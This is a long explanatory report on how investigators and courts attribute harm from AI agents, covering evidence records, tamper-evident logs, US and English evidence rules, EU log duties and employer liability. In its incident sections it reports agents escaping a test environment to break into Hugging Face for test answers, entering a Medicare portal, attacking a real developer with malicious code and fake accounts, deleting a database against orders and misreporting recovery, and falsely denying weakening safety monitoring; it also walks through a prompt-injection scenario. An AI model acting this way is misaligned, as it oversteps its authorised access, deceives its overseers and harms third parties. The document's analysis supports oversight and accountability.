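Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intrusion in July. It knew that AI agents were responsible and had a log of more than 17,000 events, but it wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it did not know which model had powered the agents. It also reported the attack to the police.

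The agents came from a test of hacking ability that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards. As OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July, they had found a way out of the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to get the test's answers. The technical report that OpenAI published later gives the dates on which the two companies made the connection:

- **17 July.** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
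- **19 July.** A security alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. Nothing yet connected them with Hugging Face.
- **20 July.** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Its own evidence also included the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

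Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of the link when it asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled. For several days, each company had half the evidence. A planted signal might have connected the two halves sooner, but only if OpenAI had searched its internal test runs as well as its customers' sessions.

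The Medicare case took much longer. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tips from the public. Agency staff read the email the next day and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records.

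OpenAI recorded the incident nearly eight weeks after the intrusion and told the agency about four weeks later. The prime minister complained that this had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first but should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

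A planted signal would probably not have shortened either delay. The protocol starts with a report from the victim, and Services Australia began to investigate only after reading the email. OpenAI knew by mid-August whose agent it was and whose portal it had entered, but the agency did not find out for another four weeks.

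## Proving what happened and who was at fault

Even if everyone agrees that the price lists left the portal through Dana's session, the supplier, her employer and Dana can still disagree about fault. To settle it, a court or an internal investigator needs four findings:

1. Who performed the act: did Dana send the request, or did the agent?
2. What caused it: which instruction, text, setting or choice by the model led to it?
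3. Was it foreseeable: could a reasonable person in the same position have expected this kind of harm beforehand?
4. Did the people involved take reasonable care: did they take the precautions that a reasonable person would have taken?

In a civil case, the party making the claim normally has to show that each disputed fact is more likely true than not. A criminal prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The same logs might therefore be enough to make someone pay the supplier but not to convict Dana.

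Each record helps with some findings more than others:

| Record | Findings it bears on | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| System log | Who acted | The account and program behind the act, and the time |
| Prompt | Cause, care | What Dana asked for and what limits she set |
| Agent's transcript | Who acted, cause | What the agent read before the act, and the tool call that followed |
| Approvals | Cause, care | Whether anyone had a chance to stop the act |
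| Permission settings | Foreseeability, care | What the agent could reach, who allowed it and since when |
| Model version | Cause, foreseeability | Which model to test, and what was publicly known about it at the time |

Delegation identifiers make the system log stronger evidence of who acted, but only as long as agents don't share their credentials. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes an agent that published its own login details so that other agents in the same test could use them.

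Investigators often have to compare two records to find the cause. Anthropic reviewed four incidents in which Claude had reached real systems during hacking tests. Claude's prompt described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. An investigator would need both the prompt and the network settings to see that the testers had meant to isolate Claude but had left it connected.

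Even a long log may lack the one field needed to tell whether an agent broke a rule. Suppose Dana's employer requires approval before any deletion. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from it whether the agent broke the rule, however many deletions it lists. Nian and colleagues prove that the same holds for any rule that a computer can check against a log. In one of their examples, the log shows that an agent queried customer records and sent an email. It doesn't show that a policy check had blocked an earlier version of the email and that a person had approved the second one. An auditor therefore can't tell whether the agent got around the check or followed the proper procedure.

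Foreseeability depends on what people knew before the act. An employer that gave an agent broad access in early 2026 could more easily argue that it did not foresee the harm than one that did so after the PocketOS deletion that April. The employer need not have foreseen the exact act, because negligence cases generally require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable. An employer could have learned from the vendor's own guide that the browser agent can reach any site where the user is signed in.

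TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear*, an opinion piece by an adviser at a security company, argues that calling an outcome unexpected will help organisations less as agents become more capable. California already bars defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy. The piece also points out that a "misconfiguration" may be evidence that someone failed to take care, even though the word suggests bad luck.

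To judge care, American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose a separate account for the agent costs $500 a year and cuts the yearly chance of losing the customer folder from 2% to 0.5%. If losing the folder would cost $200,000, the account prevents an expected loss of 1.5% × $200,000, or $3,000 a year, so leaving it out looks careless. The permission settings can prove that the employer had no such account. The probabilities are much harder to prove, because failure rates in tests don't directly predict how often incidents happen at work.

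### Three accounts of the same download

Suppose the process records show that the agent downloaded the price lists, so Dana didn't do it by hand. There are still three plausible accounts of the cause:

- Dana asked for the lists in another message.
- The agent looked up the test's error message and opened a web page with hidden text that told it to collect supplier prices.
- Nobody asked, and the agent chose to get the lists, perhaps because the failing test involved prices and it wanted realistic data.

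| Record | Dana asked for it | A web page injected it | The agent chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portal log | Dana's account | Dana's account | Dana's account |
| Prompt | Asks for the lists | Asks only for the repair | Asks only for the repair |
| Transcript before the download | Dana's request | A page containing the instruction | No instruction to get the lists |
| Approvals | She may have approved it | She may have approved it without knowing why | She may have approved it without knowing why |
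| Permission settings | Browser access to the portal | Browser access to the portal | Browser access to the portal |
| Model version | Of little use | How often this model follows planted text | How often this model oversteps |

Only the prompt and the transcript clearly distinguish the three accounts, and either may be incomplete. The transcript must contain the page as the agent received it, because the page's owner may since have changed it. If the harness kept only a summary, the hidden text may be lost. Dana may also have made her request in a session she later deleted, in which case the remaining records would make the action look like the agent's own choice. An investigator would need to check the vendor's copy or a central log for missing sessions.

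Finding planted text doesn't automatically clear Dana either, since she could have written it herself. The investigator has to find out who controlled the page and whether Dana had sent the agent there.

More than one account can be partly true. Courts usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened without a particular act. The download might not have happened without the hidden text, but it also might not have happened if the agent had used a browser profile without Dana's login. If so, the hidden text and the use of Dana's login would both be causes, and the employer could still have been careless even if the attacker was at fault.

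### What an agent's own explanation is worth

If investigators ask the agent why it downloaded the lists, its answer can be wrong even if nothing in its training encouraged it to deceive. The model has no stored record of the computation that led to the earlier choice, so it produces the answer from the text in its current prompt, much as it would explain someone else's log.

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, a company that sells tools for building software, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor. Lemkin had told it to make no more changes. The agent said that it had "panicked" and that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier state. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway, and it worked.

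An investigator can check some parts of such an explanation. A database log can confirm the delete command, and an attempt to restore the data can test whether it is lost. But "panicked" describes a human state of mind, which no log entry can confirm. An agent can also be wrong about plain facts. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had falsely denied weakening the company's safety monitoring.

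Reasoning that the model wrote before the act is better evidence than an explanation it gives afterwards, because the earlier reasoning was part of the input the model used to produce its next step. That reasoning can still be incomplete or contradictory. It may help show that the agent had read the hidden text, but it should not be the only evidence that the text caused the download.

An AI agent's "confession", such as "I violated the rules I was given", also shouldn't count as an admission by the company that runs it. US courts can admit an employee's statement about her work as evidence against her employer, but software is neither an employee nor a legal agent.

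### What a rerun can establish

An investigator can give the agent the same task again in a copy of the systems where it can do no harm. One rerun proves little, because models usually generate text partly at random, and a small early difference can lead to different actions later. The files or web pages may also have changed, and the vendor may have replaced the model. A useful rerun therefore needs the original prompt, saved copies of what the agent read, and the same settings and model version.

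Many reruns give a rate, and an investigator can test a suspected cause by comparing rates with and without it. Suppose the agent downloads the price lists in 40 of 100 reruns that include the hidden text, but in only 2 of 100 once the investigator has removed it. The chance that the text caused a download that happened with the text present is then

(40% − 2%) ÷ 40% = 95%.

This assumes that the reruns resemble the original task and that the text never prevents a download that the agent would otherwise have made. If the rate were 40% in both sets, the text would account for none of the downloads.

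If the agent never downloads the lists in 100 reruns, that doesn't prove that Dana asked for them, because a rare action may not appear in 100 runs.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used replays to investigate an incident of its own. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 during a routine hacking test. The agents had access to the open internet and ran with some safety filters disabled. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

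The transcripts left it unclear whether the model had mistaken real people for part of the exercise. In reasoning quoted by iTnews, the model judged it likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", yet it apparently still treated the developers as part of the test. AISI at first called the evidence "a mixed picture", as quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*.

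In October, AISI (2026) published an investigation that replayed the scenario with changes. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. This is evidence against the theory that the model attacked mainly because it thought the target was fictional, although it may not have believed what it was told. When the researchers asked it separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful, so it apparently had the relevant knowledge. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often stated that they were being tested, so they could behave worse outside a test.

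A replay shows what a model tends to do in a situation. It can support one explanation of the original act over another, but it can't show what happened in the original run. It is stronger evidence about later incidents, because anyone who gives the same model similar access after October 2026 will find it hard to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

### Logs that reveal changes

Dana, or an agent running under her account, could edit a transcript stored on her laptop. Her employer could also have a reason to change its logs, since it may have to pay the supplier. A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data. In a chain, the program calculates each entry's fingerprint from both the entry's text and the previous fingerprint.

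A toy version needs only simple arithmetic. Suppose a program converts the text of each entry to a number. To get the fingerprint, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the entry's number and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from zero. The table shows the original log and a version in which someone has replaced "agent" with "Dana" in the second entry:

| Entry | Original number | Original fingerprint | Changed number | Changed fingerprint |
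|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent edits the test | 31 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| 2. Agent deletes the folder | 58 | 75 | 64 | 81 |
| 3. Agent runs the tests | 12 | 37 | 12 | 79 |

If the forger changes only the text, the second entry no longer matches its fingerprint of 75. If the forger also changes that fingerprint to 81, the third entry no longer matches its own fingerprint of 37. A forger could easily match a two-digit fingerprint by trial and error, but real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has a practical way to find a different text with the same fingerprint.

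A forger who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint, so the forged log will look consistent. Detecting the forgery requires comparing the log's last fingerprint with a copy of the original, 37, kept somewhere the forger can't reach. That comparison would also reveal whether someone had cut entries off the end. A company can also have the log server sign each entry with a secret key, so that outsiders can check the log without trusting whoever stores it.

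Nian and colleagues rank logs by how well they are protected against tampering, from no protection, through append-only logs (where nobody can delete or reorder entries) and hash chains, to signed records. Only two of the approaches they surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. The tool they measured both chains and signs its records and takes a few milliseconds per call, so the time required isn't a convincing reason to leave this protection out.

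A hash chain protects entries only after they are logged, whether they are true or false. If the agent can write to the log, it can add an approval that Dana never gave, and every fingerprint will still match. An agent might also damage the record without intending to deceive anyone, for example by deleting old logs when Dana asks it to free disk space.

The harness or a gateway should therefore send each event to a separate machine that neither the agent nor Dana can write to directly. The employer's administrators will still have access to that machine, so the employer can deposit the latest fingerprint with an outside company every day to answer suspicions that they altered the records.

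### Records in US federal courts

A party that wants to use a log in a US federal court has to authenticate it by showing that it is what the party claims it is. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a jury to reach that conclusion. For a computer record, Rule 901(b)(9) lets the party present evidence that the system produces accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* cites an official memo that warned against abolishing this provision because doing so could affect "simple machine-generated evidence" such as ordinary logs.

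Dana's employer may not need a witness to authenticate the log. Rule 902(13) allows a written certificate from a qualified person instead for records that an electronic system generates, and Rule 902(14) allows the same for copies that someone has checked against the original, usually by comparing hashes. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, points out that such a certificate covers authenticity but not reliability. Dana could therefore still argue that the log was wrong.

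The other hurdle is hearsay. Courts generally exclude a person's out-of-court statement when a party uses it to prove that what the person said is true. The rule probably doesn't apply to an AI system's output, in the committee's view, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine software. An administrator's note that "Dana approved this" is a person's statement, but Rule 803(6), the business-records exception, may still let it in. The exception covers records that meet these conditions:

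- Someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event.
- The company kept it in the course of a regular activity, and making such records was its regular practice.
- A custodian or another qualified witness confirms this in court or by certificate.
- The other side doesn't show that the source or the way the company prepared the record is untrustworthy.

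A note made during normal work fits these conditions better than an incident report the employer wrote once it expected a lawsuit. Dana's own prompts are simpler to use as evidence, because the employer can use a party's own statements against her.

Courts can therefore admit most logs as evidence, but determining what the logs prove is harder. A certificate that the system worked properly doesn't show whether Dana or her agent took an action recorded with "Dana" in the user field.

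The committee has been working on proposed Rule 707, which would apply the standard for experts to AI output that resembles an expert's opinion but is offered without an expert. The party offering the output would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule would cover a detector's conclusion that an agent wrote a commit, but probably not a log entry with a time and an account name.

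Public comments on the proposed rule were mixed. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association wrote that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others thought it was too early for a rule, and most found the term "machine-generated" too broad. The American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026).

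In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules narrowed draft Federal Rule of Evidence 707 to "artificial intelligence", added a duty to give notice, and made it normal to require an expert. But it didn't put the new version forward and planned to consult technology experts in the autumn. The committee above it also took no action in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Utah's own Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence took effect on 6 March 2026, according to Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026).

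The stalled draft is still a useful guide to what a judge might ask about a detector. The questions in the accompanying note cover what records the system keeps, what it deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output, and whether independent bodies have evaluated it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the court should normally reject that result unless validation studies show a low error rate. The commit detector that was wrong about two-thirds of the commits it flagged would probably fail that test.

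The committee also holds a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 reported dealing with the issue. Under the draft, if Dana claimed that her employer had used generative AI to fabricate the transcript, she would first need evidence that could support a finding of fabrication. The employer would then have to show that the transcript was more likely than not authentic. A broken hash chain could give Dana the evidence she needs, while an intact chain would help the employer if there were an outside copy of its last fingerprint.

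### The Post Office case and the English presumption

When an organisation trusts its computer records over its workers, the workers can be convicted of crimes, as happened in England with the Post Office. Subpostmasters, who run local Post Office branches under contract, did their accounts on a system called Horizon. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office blamed the subpostmaster. According to Mayer Brown's *Technology in Disputes* (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, compared with only 90 in the previous 11 years.

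The Post Office prosecuted many of these cases itself, and as Computer Weekly reports, it didn't have to prove that Horizon had been working when the shortfall appeared. This is because courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required proof that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed it on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales.

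In theory, subpostmasters could rebut the presumption. But as Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* explains, they weren't IT experts and lacked the forensic accounting skills to find a fault. The organisation accusing them also controlled the system.

More than 500 subpostmasters took the Post Office to the High Court in a case that ended in December 2019. The court found that computer errors had caused shortfalls for which the Post Office had blamed subpostmasters. It also found that staff at Fujitsu, which had built Horizon, could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. An Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024.

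The remote changes are the closest parallel to Dana's case, because someone else's action could be recorded as that of the person who ran the branch. But Horizon's figures were sometimes wrong, whereas the supplier's portal may have worked perfectly, since it correctly recorded a request from Dana's session. Even if a court stopped presuming that computers work properly, Dana would still have to deal with an accurate record that doesn't show whether she or her agent made the request.

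Reform has been slow. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed in the House of Lords to bring back section 69. On 10 March she proposed a milder amendment, which Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) reproduces. The amendment would have abolished the presumption and allowed computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, who had long campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the House that the minister seemed to prefer changing the Criminal Procedure Rules. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

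In the debate, Lord Arbuthnot described a letter in which a minister noted that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He pointed out that criminal justice in such countries had not stopped functioning. *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (Mason, 2025) argues that the presumption that computers work correctly originated with simple instruments and shouldn't cover all software.

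The government's counterargument, according to DIGIT, is that the Post Office cases resulted from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a different presumption wouldn't have prevented. That is reasonable, but someone who has to prove that a system was reliable also has a reason to examine it. Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate, as Parallel Parliament records, how people could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. Dana would have the same problem if her employer withheld the transcript and logs.

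The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) had an item on its May agenda about computers that hold both hearsay and direct evidence, as Dana's laptop would with her messages and its automatic logs. But the next changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, didn't change the parts on expert and hearsay evidence. Procedure rules may not be able to do much more, because the committee agreed in June that the rules couldn't decide whether expert evidence was admissible, which was a matter for the common law. The presumption also comes from the common law, so the committee could probably make it easier to challenge but not abolish it. New criminal rules also wouldn't apply if Dana's employer sued her or she challenged a dismissal.

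### Log-keeping duties in the EU

Rules of evidence are of little use if nobody kept the log. The EU's AI Act requires log-keeping, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to choose job applicants or that act as safety components in certain products. It divides the duties as follows:

| Who | Duty |
|---|---|
| Provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
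| Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months |
| Deployer (the organisation that uses the system in its work) | Keep the logs under its control for a suitable period, at least six months |

Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. The logs must help identify risks and let providers and deployers monitor the system, but for most high-risk systems the Act doesn't list the fields the logs must contain. These provisions also don't require a hash chain or a field that separates an employee's actions from an agent's, so a company could comply and still be unable to tell which of them deleted a folder.

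The duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. Vendors have a separate reason to keep logs under the EU's product-liability rules, which let a court presume a defect if a vendor fails to disclose relevant evidence.

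Dana's coding agent would not normally be high-risk, so neither its vendor nor her employer would have to keep its logs under these provisions. But the list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. So if the employer bought an AI tool to judge whether Dana or her agent was behind suspicious actions, the Act could require that tool's logs to be kept.

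## The employer's liability to people outside the organisation

The customers whose files the AI agent deleted want compensation, and Dana's employer is the obvious party to ask because it held the files and probably has the money. If the employer promised in a contract to keep the files safe, the customers can rely on that promise. A company that breaks a contract generally can't excuse itself by blaming the worker or tool it used. But the contract may not cover storage, and some of the people harmed may have no contract with the employer. In either case, they need tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence.

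### Why vicarious liability does not simply transfer

If a human colleague had carelessly deleted the folder while repairing the test, the claim against the employer would be straightforward. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This rule may not apply in the same way when an AI agent deletes the folder.

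Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for a wrong that someone else has committed, such as an employee's breach of a legal duty to take care. Software has no legal duties to breach, so there is no wrong for which the employer could be vicariously liable. Vladeck (2014) wrote in *Machines Without Principals* that machines of this kind have "no attribute of legal personhood" and are instruments of the people and companies that are legal persons. He thought that fully autonomous machines might be quite different.

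English law leads to the same obstacle. In *BXB* (2023), the UK Supreme Court set out a two-stage test. A court first asks whether the relationship between the defendant and the wrongdoer was employment or akin to it, and then how closely the wrong was connected with that relationship. At the first stage, it can consider how integral the work is to the organisation, how much control the organisation has, who benefits, and how appointments begin and end. A coding agent would resemble an employee in several of these respects, but the test applies to wrongdoers, and an AI agent isn't one in law.

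Courts could extend the doctrine to cover software, but a careless extension might let companies escape liability by not controlling their AI agents. Kolt quotes a warning that agency law ties liability to control, so the more autonomous an agent is, the less likely its principal is to be liable.

When a human legal agent exceeds their authority, the injured party can often sue that person as well. Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will*, a law firm's article from April 2026, says that an AI agent can't share liability in this way, and that US courts had not yet squarely addressed how agency law applies to AI agents.

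### Treating the AI agent's act as the employer's own

The customers could argue that no second wrongdoer is necessary, because the AI agent was the employer's tool. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of US case law, supports them. One of its comments describes computer programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions in a way the user didn't expect. On this view, the customers wouldn't have to show that the agent acted in the course of employment, just as they wouldn't have to show this about a company van whose brakes failed.

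The Civil Resolution Tribunal reasoned similarly in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot case. The tribunal member called the chatbot "just a part of Air Canada's website" and held the airline responsible for everything on the site.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, reach the same conclusion by a different argument. They compare AI programs to agents that create risks but have no intentions, and hold the people and companies in the principal's position legally responsible. In their view, nobody should be able to "obtain a reduced duty of care" by using an AI agent instead of a human one.

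Even if the deletion counts as the employer's act, the customers must show that it was a legal wrong. Some wrongs require intention, such as conversion, which covers deliberate interference with someone else's property, and nobody at the company meant to delete anything. Ayres and Balkin would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) would have courts weigh several factors to decide when AI conduct counts as intentional for a particular legal purpose. Both are proposals, so the customers would be safer suing in negligence, which does not require intention.

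In a negligence claim, a court could judge one of two things:

- **The deletion.** A careful engineer who was repairing a test would not have deleted the customer folder. The employer would be liable however carefully it had set up the AI agent, just as it would be for a careless colleague.
- **The employer's decisions.** The employer would be liable only if it had been careless in the way it used the AI agent.

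Ayres and Balkin's argument about a reduced duty of care points to the first option. But they also write that holding AI agents to objective standards means holding the people and organisations behind them to reasonable care, which points to the second. The choice between the two options decides the case when everyone at the company was careful but the AI agent still deleted the files.

### Negligence in choosing, permitting or supervising the AI agent

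The customers' safer claim is that the employer itself was careless. Under the Restatement, as Kolt quotes it, a principal is liable for harm from its negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent". Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. The customers can sue without such a rule, because ordinary negligence law already covers a company that uses risky equipment carelessly.

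They could point to several decisions:

- **Choosing.** The employer may have picked a product that oversteps far more often than its competitors. The tests by Qu and colleagues showed how much products can differ even when they run the same model.
- **Permitting.** The AI agent ran under an account that could delete the customer folder, although the repair required only source code.
- **Supervising.** Nobody reviewed risky commands, and the employer may have had no separate backup.

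The second is the strongest because a separate account without access to the folder would have stopped the deletion, whatever led the model to propose it.

The harm must also have been foreseeable. Kolt doubts whether this requirement suits AI agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict. The requirement is less of an obstacle here, because only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, and the PocketOS deletion had already publicly shown this kind of harm.

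A claim that the employer was itself negligent can be hard to prove, because the employer holds most of the evidence about its settings and decisions. Courts in England and many US states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, which may be all that a business customer has suffered. An employer that took sensible precautions is not liable for negligence, even if those precautions failed.

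People whose personal data was in the folder may have an easier claim in the EU. If the deletion resulted from a breach of the General Data Protection Regulation and caused them damage, the employer must compensate them unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible. In a 2024 case against the German company juris, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company can't avoid liability merely by showing that someone under its authority disobeyed instructions. A company probably couldn't avoid liability by blaming its software either.

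### Vicarious liability for the employee's careless use

Dana is a person and an employee, so her employer can be liable for a wrong she commits. The customers would have to prove that she used the AI agent carelessly and that this led to the deletion. They would have a good case if she had ignored a company rule against running the agent on a laptop with access to customer files, or had approved every command in advance after being warned not to.

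In fact, she did something more ordinary and left the AI agent to work alone. If her employer expected engineers to work that way, a court might well find that she acted as a reasonable engineer would.

What counts as reasonable can also change with the technology. Ayres and Balkin argue that people who use a chatbot to write about someone else must, for now, check its output for false claims before publishing it, but may be able to rely on it once such errors are rare. By the same reasoning, leaving an AI agent unattended will become easier to defend if out-of-scope actions become rarer.

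The claims based on Dana's carelessness and on the employer's own negligence partly offset each other's weaknesses. The more closely Dana followed company practice, the harder it is to call her careless, but the more reason there is to question the practice itself. If she had secretly installed an AI agent that the company had banned, the employer might show that it had taken care, but her breach of the ban would help the customers show that she was careless.

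| Route | What the customers must prove | The employer's best reply | Prospects for the deleted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer's own act | The AI agent was the employer's tool, and the deletion was a legal wrong | Nobody intended the deletion, and everyone took care | Uncertain |
| The employer's negligence | The employer omitted a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the loss | It took the usual precautions | Good, because the AI agent had access it didn't need |
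| Vicarious liability for Dana | Dana was careless in the course of her job | She followed normal practice | Weak, unless she broke a rule or ignored a warning |

### Whether an unrelated act escapes

The employer might reply that it isn't liable for the deletion of customer files because that had nothing to do with repairing a test. This argument concerns scope of employment, which limits vicarious liability to wrongs that belong to the job.

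Under section 7.07 of the Restatement, employees act within the scope of employment when they perform assigned work or do something else under the employer's control. They act outside it when they follow an independent course of conduct without intending to serve any purpose of the employer. A driver who causes an accident while making a delivery is within the scope, but one who causes an accident while taking the van to a friend's party is probably outside it.

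The scope-of-employment argument fails for the deletion, because the wrong attributed to the employer is Dana's careless use of the AI agent. She was using it to repair a test, which was her job, even though the deletion was unrelated to that task. Claims based on the employer's own act or negligence don't depend on scope of employment.

Under the close-connection test, English courts ask whether the wrong was so closely connected with what the employee was authorised to do that it can "fairly and properly" count as done in the course of employment. In *BXB*, the Supreme Court stressed that the test isn't met merely because the wrong would not have happened without the job.

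Two cases show the limits of vicarious liability. In *Morrison* (2020), an internal auditor at a supermarket chain leaked his colleagues' personal data out of anger at earlier disciplinary proceedings. The chain was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a vendetta against it. In its press summary, the UK Supreme Court added that putting the data online was not part of his "field of activities". In *BXB*, an elder of a Jehovah's Witness congregation raped a member of the congregation at his home. His role was akin to employment, but the claim failed because he was not doing any work as an elder at the time.

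Dana's careless use of the AI agent for a company repair would normally pass the test. A company ban on using the agent this way might not change that, because English courts have long distinguished between forbidding a way of doing the job and limiting the job itself. A nineteenth-century bus company had to pay for a crash even though it had told its drivers not to race other buses.

The result could be different if Dana had told the AI agent to take the price lists for a business of her own. She would then have been pursuing a private aim, and *Morrison* would support her employer's defence. *Morrison* would help much less if she had wanted to use the prices to negotiate a better deal for the company.

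Purpose is a workable criterion for Dana, but it would be a poor one for the AI agent if courts ever extended vicarious liability to software. Lawyers could describe the deletion either as an attempt to get the test to pass, which served the employer, or as the destruction of customer files, which served nobody. With a human employee, a court can look for a motive, such as the auditor's anger. The AI agent's written reasoning might mention freeing up disk space, but such text is unreliable evidence of why the model chose the command.

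Older legal writing assumed that this problem couldn't arise. Kolt quotes a 2000 article in which Radin wrote that a computer "will not embark on a frolic of its own", "frolic" being the traditional word for an employee's private detour. Kolt observes that such remarks came decades before today's AI agents, and that there is now limited but growing evidence of AI agents pursuing something like self-interest.

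Prompt injection would make a purpose test even less suitable. An AI agent that follows instructions planted by an attacker is serving the attacker's purpose, so the employer could argue that the act was outside the scope of the job. If that argument succeeded, the employer would escape liability even when it had left the agent open to manipulation.

### Purchases and promises the employer did not want

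Suppose the AI agent had also used the supplier's portal to order $8,000 of parts. The supplier would want to know whether it had a contract with Dana's employer.

A human legal agent who has actual authority can bind the principal, and that authority covers whatever the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant who has to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant probably has authority to pick a $150 courier over services that cost $100 and $75, because the boss named the goal but not the method. Software has no beliefs, but a court could ask what a reasonable assistant would have inferred from Dana's request. A reasonable assistant would not order parts to repair a software test.

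Apparent authority may still bind the employer. It protects an outsider who reasonably believes that someone has authority, if the belief comes from something the principal did. Here the employer had given Dana an account on the portal, and the order came from that account. The supplier might not have known that software was involved, in which case it would have believed that Dana herself had authority to place the order. If her account had a limit of $5,000 and the supplier knew this, it couldn't reasonably have believed that she had authority to place an $8,000 order.

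An employer can also become bound by ratifying an unauthorised act. Venable explains that a principal does this if it learns the material facts and then accepts the act or its benefits, and that failing to challenge the act can have the same effect. If the employer uses the parts, it will have to pay for them. It should therefore cancel an unwanted order as soon as it finds out. Torts can be ratified too, so an employer would weaken its defence if it learned how the AI agent had got the price lists and then used them in negotiations.

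Connecticut's statute on electronic contracts, which Ayres and Balkin quote, allows electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The employer therefore can't avoid the contract merely because nobody saw the agent's order. But under the federal E-SIGN Act, the agent's action must also be legally attributable to the party it would bind, and the employer could still dispute that it is.

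Ayres and Balkin argue that if an AI agent makes a contract for a principal, the principal can't object that it didn't know what the agent was doing. Desai and Riedl explain that agency law protects outsiders because nobody could rely on an agent if principals could keep the profitable contracts and disown the others. If a principal could disown a contract made by an AI agent, the seller would have nobody to hold to it, whereas a human agent who conceals that they are acting for someone else becomes a party to the contract.

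*Moffatt* is often cited as authority for holding companies to what their software promises, but the Civil Resolution Tribunal didn't decide it on apparent authority. It treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, which required the customer to prove five things:

1. Air Canada owed him a duty of care.
2. The statement about the discount was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. Air Canada made the statement negligently.
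4. The customer reasonably relied on it.
5. He lost money as a result.

The customer had paid $1,630.36 for two flights that should have cost $979.48, so he received the difference of $650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

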